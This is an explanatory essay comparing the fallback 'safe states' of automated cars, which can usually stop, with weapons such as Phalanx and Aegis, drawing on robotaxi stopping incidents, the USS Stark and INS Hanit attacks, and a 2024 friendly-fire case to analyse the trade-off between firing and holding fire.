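# Why weapons often lack a safe state, unlike automated cars that can stop

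## What a safe state is, and why stopping usually works for a car

A safe state is a condition with an acceptably low risk of harm that a system can enter after a fault or an unexpected event. Most everyday machines reach one by switching off. A gas boiler whose flame goes out closes its valve, and a lift that loses power clamps its brakes. An automated car is a harder case because it may be moving fast among other vehicles when something goes wrong. It can still usually slow down and stop, which leaves the people around it safer than if it had kept driving.

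Many weapons have no comparable safe state. A ship's defensive gun, such as the American Phalanx, can be ordered or set to hold fire, but if the approaching missile is real, it may then hit the ship. A missile in flight cannot stop. US policy requires an autonomous weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its set limits to end the engagement or request an operator's input, but whether this results in a safe state depends a good deal on the weapon.

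Most of the terms used to discuss this problem come from civilian engineering. A fail-safe system is designed to enter a harmless state after a failure, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system is designed to keep working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. In a degraded mode, which lies between the two, the system continues with fewer functions, tighter limits or more human approval. The fallback is the action that takes a system from normal operation towards a safe state or a degraded mode. It helps to distinguish this action from the state it leads to, because a system can carry out its fallback exactly as designed and still end up in a dangerous state.

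Aircraft are the standard civilian example of a system that cannot stop. An airliner that shut down its flight controls at cruising altitude would crash. Its safe state is on the ground, perhaps an hour away, and the crew can get there only if the aircraft keeps flying. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, singles out crewed aircraft as a class that may need fail-operational behaviour for this reason.

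Such behaviour has to be designed for in advance. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) give each fault a policy for what the car must do afterwards: drive on normally, drive on in a degraded form, or only carry out a manoeuvre to a stop. Which sensors, computers and power supplies have to survive depends on both the fault and the policy, so the same broken part can call for different spare hardware in two cars with different duties. If a designer cannot count on the car stopping, more of its parts must be kept from failing together.

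In driving automation, an operational design domain is the set of conditions that engineers designed an automated system to work in, such as places, weather, times of day and kinds of road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016, includes the example of a vehicle that runs only inside one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The standard also defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to make a crash less likely when the trip cannot or should not continue.

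That definition does not include the word "safe". In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) adopt an earlier taxonomy in which a safe state poses no unreasonable risk, and they warn that a minimal risk condition can exceed that threshold. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) describe the condition as merely the least risky one available in the situation, so a condition can qualify even when every option is bad.

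### One fallback from start to finish

Suppose a driverless taxi has what SAE International calls Level 4 automation, which means the system must manage its own fallback and nobody on board needs to be ready to drive. The taxi is working in a city centre when fog comes down.

The system first has to detect that it is leaving its design domain. It can remain within that domain even when the quality of its sensor data dips. SAE International gives the example of a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines but can bridge a short worn stretch with a digital map or by following the vehicle ahead. Fog is an easy trigger to recognise because designers expect it. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly thirty reasons why a car might begin the manoeuvre, from a hardware fault or a lost radio link to flash ice. They reserve one category for events that the design never took into account, including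 combinations that engineers had ruled out as too improbable. Software that checks conditions against a list of known limits will presumably catch those events late, if at all.

The car may then stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder, or drive itself back to a depot, depending on which components still work and what surrounds it. During the manoeuvre it may limit its speed (called limp-home mode), and it may operate outside its design domain for a while, which is unavoidable if the fog is already there. In SAE International's example of a city-centre vehicle, the car switches on its hazard lights, moves to the road shoulder, parks, and summons emergency assistance.

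If a fault is so severe that the automated driving system can no longer control the car's motion, a separate, cruder vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop along its existing path. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from reaching a minimal risk condition, because neither a person nor software has chosen where the car stops.

Under the EU rules that Kröger and Brettin review, a stopped car may leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. A remote operator looks at the car's interior and surroundings through its cameras, considers the result of a health check, and either returns the car to traffic or arranges for its removal. Kröger and Brettin found little guidance in regulations and standards on how to do this, and they think operator errors are likely because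 someone who has been watching an uneventful screen must suddenly understand a complicated scene. Still, the operator normally has minutes to work with and can wait for the facts before deciding.

### Three tests, and why a car usually passes them

The rest of the subject depends on three tests of any proposed fallback state: whether the system can reach it in time, whether it can remain there, and whether being there has only minor consequences even if the threat is real.

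Bringing a car to a safe stop is mostly a matter of physics. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about two seconds and fourteen metres, and a backup power source can keep it braking if the main supply has failed. Staying stopped is even easier, because a parked car needs no fuel and no further decisions. It can stand on the shoulder until a tow truck arrives, whereas an aircraft in a holding pattern uses up the fuel it needs to land.

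The test of cost needs some translation, since cars do not normally face threats in the military sense. Suppose that the car's software reports an obstacle ahead and cannot tell whether the obstacle exists. If it does, stopping is the right response. If it does not, the passengers lose a few minutes. The stop is cheap on either supposition, so the car can stop without first settling the question. Now put a defensive gun in the same position, with a radar track that may or may not be a missile. Holding fire is the right response if the track is false and possibly a fatal one if the track is true. The price of the fallback depends on the very fact about which the system is uncertain.​

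Other drivers also help keep a stopped car safe, because they don't want to hit it and most will brake or steer round it. Nobody has studied which patterns make the car stop in order to attack it once it has, whereas an enemy has every reason to do that with a weapon.

### Where a stop does harm

Even a car can fail these tests when it stops. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Stopping Fails* that stopping relies on surrounding traffic being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle, and they collect public cases in which traffic could not.

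A needless stop usually does little harm in a car, but the braking can cause a rear-end collision. In an earlier study, several of the engineers behind the teleoperation paper simulated a remotely driven car that loses its radio link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time. Brettin and colleagues report that this fallback counts as unsafe under the study's assumptions. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, attributes half of the self-driving crashes in California in 2023 to possible false detections, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist and the vehicle behind runs into it.

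In other cases the car stops without incident but in the wrong place. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe two from San Francisco in 2022. In June more than half a dozen robotaxis blocked a street for a couple of hours until employees moved them by hand, and in September one stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. About ten more stopped together in the narrow streets of the city's North Beach district in 2023. Robotaxis stalled again during San Francisco's power cut of December 2025. Tandon and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a power outage, where cars stopped abruptly and human drivers swerved around them. Outages are a hard test because they can affect many cars at once.

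The most serious cases involve emergency services. After a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, in 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the roadway and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the scene. The car had hit nobody and the stop was harmless to anyone inside it, but it delayed help for people elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much these incidents count against stopping. The reports come largely from news stories, city complaints and public hearings, and we can't calculate how often stops go badly without knowing how many go well. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge a minimal risk condition by how often cars resort to it, how risky the resting position is, and how reliably someone resolves the situation. This is probably the right kind of measure.

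On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It had no sensors that could detect a person under its body, and it dragged her some 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. Tandon and colleagues list the case in a table of stopping incidents, but by Cummings's account, the car dragged her because it moved again after stopping. Pulling over is usually the better manoeuvre because it clears the lane. Here, the car had already stopped and moved again because its model of its surroundings was wrong, so it failed to remain in the fallback state.

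### From cars to defence

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, applies lessons from cars to weapons most directly. She argues that crash data from self-driving cars can stand in for missing military data, because US regulators require the cars' operators to report crashes, while armed forces rarely publish the failures of their AI systems. She uses the car data to argue for physical test ranges and shared evaluation protocols, and against relying on simulation alone. She does not discuss minimal risk conditions, or what a weapon should do where a car would pull over. But she observes that self-driving companies depend on remote staff to help cars out of difficulty, while weapons move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully. If she is right, a weapon often cannot use the last step of the car's fallback, which is to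 call for help and wait.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, carry the design domain itself into defence, though of computer networks. Their subject is software that responds to intrusions without waiting for an analyst. They define its permitted domain as a subset of all combinations of four things:

ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

A is the classes of asset that the software may touch, T is the time windows in which it may act, D is the sensitivity of the data involved, and P is the responses it can make, such as raising an alert or isolating a machine. The software is always in one of four control states: advising a human, taking reversible action, taking high-impact action, or halted. For each state, the operators estimate the probability that a qualified person could override the software within a set time.

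The halt in Kang and colleagues' framework is the counterpart of the car's stop. An operator must be able to trigger it through two independent channels, and it must not open new paths for an attacker. But both of the scenarios on which they try out the framework are false alarms. In one, the software mistakes an approved bulk migration of files for ransomware. In the other, it mistakes login failures caused by clock drift for an attack on user accounts. Halting looks good in both because there is no intruder. They do not work through a halt during a real attack, when the harm from halting would matter most. Their remedy for the login case includes milder measures, such as limiting the rate of login attempts, that would slow a real attacker while doing less damage to legitimate users. This kind of degraded mode may be more useful than the halt.

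An older argument in the weapons literature has a similar gap. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats the human operator as the fail-safe. A semi-autonomous weapon performs a task, then stops and waits for approval, so a person can halt a malfunction before it does further damage. An autonomous weapon does more damage the longer a failure goes uncorrected, and in the extreme case it keeps engaging the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. This is a good reason to want a way of stopping, but Scharre's measure of damage potential covers only what the malfunctioning system itself might do, and leaves out what an attacker does while the system waits. Although he tells armed forces to weigh the disadvantages of keeping a human in the loop, he does not analyze the waiting state separately.

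Sofia and colleagues come closest to naming the problem. They write that halting outside the validated conditions suits many civilian systems, but that in defence inaction can amount to mission failure, and continuing in a degraded state is often preferable. They want designers to build in adjustable thresholds for acceptable risk and planned transitions between modes. They do not examine particular weapons to see which have a usable degraded mode, and some may have none.

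The question becomes pressing when a weapon relies on machine learning to recognise its targets. A recogniser trained and validated on images of armoured vehicles in dry summer terrain might have to work in snow, against vehicles under unfamiliar netting. A monitoring program may be able to flag that the images no longer resemble the validated ones. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) explain that detecting a problem is not enough, because engineers must also identify and verify the right fallback. For example, a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot by itself determine whether the car should brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop.

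An automated car that detects unfamiliar conditions can nearly always stop, and stopping is usually safe enough. A weapon's designers have to choose between worse options. If the weapon holds fire whenever it can't identify a target confidently, an enemy can disable it with paint, netting or decoys. If it fires on doubtful targets, it will sooner or later hit friendly forces or civilians. Better detection of unfamiliar conditions alerts the operators to this problem sooner but doesn't give them a safe option.

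## The Phalanx gun and ships hit without firing back

Phalanx is an automatic gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. Navies call this role point defence, which means protecting one ship at short range against weapons aimed at it. The US Navy commissioned Phalanx after Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, and had fully equipped its first ship with it by 1980.

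A crew can immediately stop the Phalanx gun from firing and can hold fire for as long as they like, so the only one of the three safe-state tests in doubt is whether holding fire does too much harm.

### How the gun works

Phalanx puts a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon, two radar antennas and a computer on a single mount, and needs little from the ship except electricity, cooling water and a compass heading. One antenna searches the surrounding area and measures the range, bearing, speed, heading and height of any object it finds. The computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it is heading straight for the ship or could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits. If the object meets all these criteria, the mount turns to face it and the second, more precise antenna starts tracking it.

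All of these criteria concern motion. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing, Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that identifies friendly aircraft by their transponder replies. A friendly jet flying towards the ship at a suitable speed can therefore qualify as a target. Helicopter blades could also make the original radar register a much faster approach than the real one. A later version of the radar fixed this.

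Once the gun opens fire, its tracking antenna follows the outgoing bullets as well as the target. The computer calculates how close the bullets will pass to the target and shifts the aim to bring that distance to zero. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting, and by one estimate it makes the gun about ten times as lethal. The bullets are dense metal darts with no explosive. Early versions of the gun fired 3,000 a minute, and later ones fired 4,500.

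Whether the gun fires depends on its mode. In automatic mode, it fires without further permission unless an operator overrides it with the hold-fire control. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and an operator has to give the order. In standby, the gun has power but does not engage targets.

The gun's modes differ most in what happens when the crew does nothing. In automatic, the gun fires at any track that meets its criteria, whether the track is a missile or a friendly aircraft, while in manual or standby it does not fire unless the crew acts. A crew can therefore hold fire without deciding to, by leaving the gun in manual or standby and failing to notice an attack.

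### The time available

A missile flying a few metres above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is fairly close. A ship's radar can first detect it at a distance, in kilometres, of about

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. Each square root corresponds to the distance from one of them to the point where the line of sight grazes the sea. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight downward bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. With an antenna at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 kilometres. A subsonic missile such as the French Exocet covers roughly 300 metres a second, so it arrives about 84 seconds after it comes into view. Doubling the height of the antenna would add only some 22 seconds.

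Phalanx can use only the last part of that period. The table combines the horizon calculation with Naval Gazing's ranges for the early version of the gun and a common figure for its effective range.

| Event | Distance from ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile rises above the radar horizon | 25 km | 84 s |
| Phalanx search antenna detects it | 5.5 km | 18 s |
| Tracking antenna acquires it | 4.2 km | 14 s |
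| Gun opens fire | 1.8 km | 6 s |
| Missile enters effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s |
| Closest kill that the original specification allowed | 0.2 km | 0.7 s |

The system takes about three seconds to react to a new target, which fits this schedule better than a human decision does. An operator in manual mode who first learns of the missile when the tracking antenna acquires it has about eight seconds to judge what it is and give the order. If the operator hesitates until the missile is within effective range, five seconds remain, and the gun needs some of those to hit it. A missile flying at 700 metres a second would arrive 36 seconds after crossing the horizon and would be within the gun's effective range for about two seconds.

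The gun also has to destroy the missile some distance away, because the wreckage keeps moving toward the ship. In a 1983 exercise, the Phalanx aboard USS Antrim hit a target drone close to the ship. Debris bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

A crew can put the gun in automatic mode minutes or hours before these few seconds begin, because an aircraft is approaching or intelligence officers have warned of an attack. This gives the crew enough time to decide, but they have to do so before anyone knows what the gun will be shooting at.

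### What the record of missile attacks shows

Ships with Phalanx have come under missile fire so rarely that the gun has almost no combat record. The best historical evidence on the value of defending a ship comes from a wider count of missile attacks in Schulte's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (1994). Schulte collected 25 incidents and groups of incidents between 1967 and 1992. He sorted the targets into ships with no defences, mostly merchant vessels; ships that could have defended themselves but did not, because of surprise, inattention or broken equipment; and ships that did defend themselves.

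| Target | Missiles | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate from 4 May 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 63 | 57.5 | 91% | 98% |
| Could have defended itself, did not | 38 | 26 | 68% | 63% |
| Defended itself | 121 | 32 | 26% | 45% |

(The half is a near miss that sank a wooden fishing boat.)

Schulte's arithmetic is right, but the 26% depends heavily on one war. In October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian boats fired 47 Soviet-made Styx missiles at Israeli vessels, which used decoys, jamming and fast manoeuvres, and every missile missed. Without those 47, the hit rate for defended ships rises to 32 in 74, or 43%. The later figures are even more sensitive to which attacks are counted. Schulte starts them with the attack on the British destroyer HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War. One day earlier, British helicopters had fired four missiles at two Argentine patrol boats, whose crews shot back, and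 all four had hit. Including those four raises the later hit rate from 45% to 54%.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. A British frigate used chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar, to divert two Exocets, which then sank the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor. Schulte counts both missiles twice, as misses against the frigate and as hits on the supply ship. He describes the supply ship as defended in his text but lists it with the undefended warships in his table. Moving it to the defended group changes each overall rate by at most two percentage points.

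A more serious limitation is that the count does not separate guns from other defences. "Defended" covers decoys, jamming and manoeuvre as well as shooting, and Schulte credits most of the success to the decoys. Phalanx had not shot down any incoming missiles, and the only confirmed case he found of a ship doing so was in 1991, when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester used a missile.

The gap between 68% and 26% also doesn't measure the effect of deciding to fire, because the crews who defended themselves had seen the attack coming, and many of them were in small, fast boats that are hard to hit anyway. Most of the others were taken by surprise, and had not chosen to hold fire after looking at a doubtful track. A crew that did choose to hold fire could still launch chaff, and would probably be hit less than 68% of the time.

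The rates are also per missile, not per ship. Ryan Hilger, a US Navy engineering officer writing on the website Station HYPO, gives 68% as the chance that an undefended warship will be hit, but that is the chance for each missile. If two missiles each have a 68% chance of hitting, and the chances are independent, the ship is hit at least once about 90% of the time. At 26% each, the figure is about 45%.

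These caveats matter because later work relied on the numbers. Schulte's thesis adviser, Wayne Hughes, drew on them for his widely used equations of missile combat. According to the Navy League, an American association that supports the sea services, an assumption taken from those small-ship engagements deeply influenced later thinking about missile defence. The count is good evidence that an alert ship fares much better than a surprised one, but it gives little indication of how much of the difference a gun like Phalanx would make.

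### USS Stark

Schulte counts the American frigate USS Stark among the undefended warships. An Iraqi aircraft attacked it in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the US Navy's formal investigation and reconstructed the evening almost minute by minute. The Department of the Navy (2018) released his findings under freedom of information law.

American controllers had been tracking the aircraft and passing its position to Stark for about an hour. At around 20:15, the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, who was responsible for defending the ship, to keep a close eye on it. At about 20:50, the sailor who operated the Phalanx left the combat information centre, where the crew controls sensors and weapons, to go to the toilet. He did not tell either officer on watch. Stark's own radar picked up the aircraft at 20:58.

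At 21:03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked permission to radio it a standard warning. The tactical action officer told him to wait. Two minutes later the aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. It launched an Exocet at 21:07. At about the same time, the tactical action officer saw on radar that the aircraft had changed course. He sent for the captain, who did not answer the call to his cabin. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, but at first the crew took it for another vessel.

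The second missile left the aircraft at 21:08, as Stark's crew was sending its first radio warning. A sailor ran outside to arm the chaff launchers, which took about 45 seconds, more than half the time that the horizon calculation allows for the whole defence. The lookout's warning of an inbound missile reached the bridge but not the tactical action officer. The first missile struck at about 21:09 and did not explode, though its fuel burned inside the ship. The second hit 20 to 30 seconds later and exploded. The attack killed 37 sailors. Stark fired nothing, and its Phalanx remained in standby throughout.

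There is some evidence that the crew deliberately held fire, rather than failing to see that they were under attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel said afterwards that he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued in his defense that he was sailing under rules meant to avoid a diplomatic incident. A 1988 U.S. Naval Institute article describes Iraq as practically an ally at the time. Iraqi aircraft had flown some 330 similar missions in nine months without attacking an American warship, and shooting down an Iraqi plane by mistake was among the outcomes US commanders most wanted to avoid.

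But the rules did not require Stark to wait. They included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Captains were also to take graduated steps as a situation developed. Three days earlier, the crew of another American ship, USS Coontz, had done this when an Iraqi Mirage approached. They asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. None of these steps required anyone to shoot at a friendly aircraft.

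Sharp's findings point mainly to a failure to notice. Nobody in the combat information centre proposed firing the Phalanx, so the question of forbidding it never came up. The gun was not even set to manual, the setting Brindel described as normal. In the last minute or so the executive officer said, "Let him know who we are," which suggests that he still thought the problem was mistaken identity. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy had reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer and that both were to leave the service.

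But the two explanations are connected, because the crew's failure to notice the missiles might not have mattered if the gun had been in automatic. With the gun in standby, the ship's last defence depended on somebody noticing them in time and on the gun then being ready. Naval Gazing (2025) describes standby as a mode for warming the gun up, so leaving it also takes time. A slow return to service is merely inconvenient for a parked car, but a weapon that is holding fire may have to leave its fallback state faster than it entered it.

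The crew had made a similar trade-off with a smaller device. An operator of the ship's electronic warfare system had switched off its audible missile alarm. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, he said it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. Switching it off stopped the distraction but also removed a warning that people in the room might have heard.

It is still uncertain whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. The missiles came from 30 degrees off the port bow, near the edge of the arc in which the Phalanx could fire, and Stark never turned to give the gun a clear shot. The crew had not done the gun's pre-action calibration since March. The gun had also been failing one of its tests intermittently, which investigators traced to a badly connected wire. The captain had been told, however, that it would work in its battle setting.

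### INS Hanit

The Israeli case is closer to a deliberate decision to leave the defences off. On 14 July 2006, during the war in Lebanon, the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah fired an Iranian-supplied C-802 missile from the shore and hit INS Hanit, one of Israel's most advanced warships, off Beirut, killing four sailors. Hanit's Barak missile defence system could have intercepted the C-802, but it was switched off.

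The explanations changed as the inquiry went on. In the navy's initial account, which Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* for the Israeli news site Ynet, the system could automatically intercept any approaching missile or aircraft, and the navy had left it off because many Israeli aircraft were flying in the area. In October, The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack* emphasized intelligence more, reporting that senior officers said they had deactivated Barak because they did not know Hezbollah had such a missile.

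The final findings, delivered in November, also identified a failure of command. An officer had switched off the system about an hour before the attack without telling the captain, according to The Jerusalem Post. That morning another officer had suggested that Hezbollah might have Iranian anti-ship missiles, but his superiors had dismissed the idea as imaginary. Greenberg, in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, adds that the crew had not told the captain about a fault in one of the ship's main radars. Kessner (2006), in *Committee*, quotes a statement in which the Israeli military blamed deficiencies in how the forces understood the "operational reality".

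These explanations are compatible. Leaving the defence off protected Israeli pilots, and it seemed to carry no risk because the navy believed there was no missile to defend against. The decision would have been reasonable if that belief had been true, but it was false, and the crew had no time to correct the mistake. For several hours after the explosion, the ship's command did not know exactly what had happened.

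The inquiry panel concluded that the attack should have been stopped, but the head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, disagreed. He pointed out that two other ships nearby had detected the missile and mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon, and argued that Hanit would have been hit even with her systems working. His argument is persuasive if a person had to approve the interception, since Hanit's crew might well have made the same mistake, but much weaker if Barak had been in automatic mode. The navy's first account, however, had described automatic mode as too dangerous with so many friendly aircraft nearby.

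Hanit's officers, like Stark's, noticed less than they should have, but someone aboard Hanit had also actively disabled the defence, which nobody did on Stark. Katz reported in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers* that the chief of staff reprimanded officers involved in the failures, including the electronics officer who had switched off the system, but let them stay in the military.

### When Phalanx did fire

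On 30 January 2024, the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile that the Houthi movement had fired from Yemen into the Red Sea. According to Naval Gazing, this was the first hostile missile a Phalanx had destroyed, more than forty years after the gun entered service. Few details are public beyond the fact that the missile was within a mile of the ship. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers a mile in five or six seconds. If the crew had held fire to identify the object, the gun would have been of little use.

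One interception shows that the situation for which the gun's designers built the automatic mode can arise even on a ship with longer-range defences, but it isn't enough to establish how reliable the gun is.

The gun's mistakes are better documented than its successes. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was a few miles from the battleship USS Missouri, with its Phalanx set to acquire targets automatically. When Missouri launched chaff as a defence against a missile, Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the battleship. Most accounts place this during an Iraqi attack with two Silkworm missiles. Naval Gazing, following a more detailed history, places it a few hours later, after another missile warning, and reports one slight injury where other accounts report none.

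During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx aboard USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired on it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. Holding fire after the first burst would have been safe, since the drone was already disabled and had never been a threat.

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising against a target that a US Navy A-6 Intruder was towing over the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx gun tracked the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that Yūgiri's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. Human approval is supposed to catch such errors, but it can do so only if the person approving knows what the gun is pointing at.

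### Comparing the losses

A rough calculation can put the two kinds of error on the same scale. Let p be the chance that an approaching track is a hostile missile rather than a friendly aircraft. Let L_ship be the number of lives lost when a missile hits the ship, and L_friend the number lost if the ship shoots down a friendly aircraft. With Schulte's overall rates, the expected losses are:

Firing: 0.26 · p · L_ship + (1 − p) · L_friend

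Holding fire: 0.68 · p · L_ship

Firing still leaves a 26% chance that a real missile gets through, and it destroys the aircraft if the track is friendly. Holding fire never harms the aircraft, but it raises the chance of a hit from a real missile to 68%. The expected losses are equal when

p = L_friend / (L_friend + 0.42 · L_ship)

If L_ship is 37, the number killed on Stark, and the friendly aircraft has a crew of two, like the one that Yūgiri shot down, then firing loses fewer lives on average whenever p is above 2 / (2 + 15.5), or about 0.11. If the aircraft is instead an airliner carrying 290 people, the number killed when an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, firing loses fewer lives on average only when p is above about 0.95.

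At p = 0.5, for example, the expected loss from holding fire is about 12.6 lives in both cases. The expected loss from firing is about 5.8 lives if the possible friend is the two-person aircraft, and about 150 if it is the airliner.

These numbers are illustrative and change with the inputs. Schulte estimates that missile attacks killed about a tenth of a ship's crew on average, which would mean 21 deaths on a frigate of Stark's class.

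| Inputs | Break-even p, aircraft with 2 aboard | Break-even p, airliner with 290 aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte's overall rates, 37 deaths | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Schulte's overall rates, 21 deaths | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| His rates from 4 May 1982, 37 deaths | 0.23 | 0.98 |

The model counts only lives, and it assumes that everyone aboard a friendly aircraft dies, although both crew members of the A-6 survived. Its hit rates come from ships that defended themselves mostly with decoys, so it probably overstates the gun's effectiveness. It also assumes that a ship that holds fire does nothing else to defend itself, although the crew could launch chaff. The formula considers only one missile, but the 37 deaths on Stark came from two.

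Still, for any of these inputs, both firing and holding fire carry some risk unless p is exactly zero, in which case holding fire carries none. Even when the track is certainly a missile, it may still hit the ship after the gun fires.

The formula also helps explain what went wrong on Stark. If Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions without attacking an American warship, the chance that any particular flight would do so was presumably well under one in a hundred. Shooting at the aircraft at 21:00 would have been a bad decision given those odds. By 21:08 two missiles were in the air, and a gun firing at them would have put no friendly aircraft at risk. Holding fire had been the better choice for most of the hour, and the crew did not notice when that changed.

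## Aegis and the friendly aircraft shot at in 2024

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, usually gives its crew more time to act than the few seconds a Phalanx crew has. It connects a long-range radar and computers to most of the ship's weapons, so the crew can shoot at a distant target and still have other weapons left if they miss or decide to wait.

### Range, layers and doctrine

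The SPY-1 radar on most Aegis ships has four flat antennas, each covering a quarter of the horizon. It steers its beams electronically and can follow more than a hundred objects while searching for others. For each object, the computers keep a track, a running record of its position, height, speed and, as far as it is known, identity.

The ship's main long-range weapon is the Standard Missile-2 (SM-2). The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) gives its range as up to 90 nautical miles, about 167 kilometres. At shorter ranges the ship can use a smaller missile, the Evolved SeaSparrow, which reaches roughly 50 kilometres, then its guns, and finally Phalanx. An attacker flying at 300 metres a second needs more than nine minutes to cross the SM-2's full range and under three minutes to cross the SeaSparrow's.

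These layers give the crew a partial fallback. If they are unsure about a track 100 kilometres away, they can let it come closer while they call it on the radio, ask another ship or watch whether it turns. They lose one chance to shoot by waiting, but they still have others. Once the track reaches the last layer, holding fire is as dangerous as it is for a ship with only a Phalanx.

How long the crew can wait depends a good deal on how high the target is flying. By the horizon formula used for Phalanx, an antenna 15 metres up can detect an aircraft at 3,000 metres from about 240 kilometres away, but a sea-skimming missile from only about 25 kilometres. Against such a missile, the ship can't use the outer part of the SM-2's range unless another radar, such as the one on the carrier's E-2D Hawkeye aircraft, has detected it first.

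Crews decide in advance how much of the shooting to automate. They enter "doctrine" statements, which are rules for how the system treats tracks based on traits such as speed, height, direction and identity. Scharre describes the settings in *Army of None* (2018). Under manual control, a person engages each track directly. Semi-Auto and Auto SM automate more of the preparation, but a person must still act before anything fires. Under Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that fits the rule unless someone intervenes. A captain could therefore automate the response to fast, low objects coming from an enemy coast and keep everything else manual.

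But all the layers depend on the same tracks, so a friendly jet that is mislabelled at 100 kilometres will still be mislabelled at 10 unless somebody corrects it.

Aegis has a built-in safeguard against firing on friendly aircraft. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship automatically sends an IFF challenge before any missile shot. If the target gives a valid reply in Mode 5, the encrypted military form of IFF, the system will not fire at it. But if the system registers no valid reply, the safeguard does not block the shot, whether the target is an enemy missile, a friendly jet with a dead transponder, or a friendly jet whose reply was lost inside the ship's own computers.

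### The night of 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. A year later, the Navy published a redacted version of its 152-page investigation, which U.S. Fleet Forces Command summarised in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

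The cruiser and the carrier had little practice working together. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's officers took no part in planning the group's first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen, launched on the evening of 21 December. The sailors on watch in its combat information center did not understand when the jets would leave or how they were supposed to come back.

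The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. The carrier group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and heard reports of more drones in the air. Gettysburg's captain was surprised when commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence, and he called his superiors to voice concern. By then, according to Marine Corps Times, the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times. Gettysburg's crew therefore had good reason to expect missiles, unlike Stark's crew, who had learned from hundreds of harmless flights not to expect an attack.

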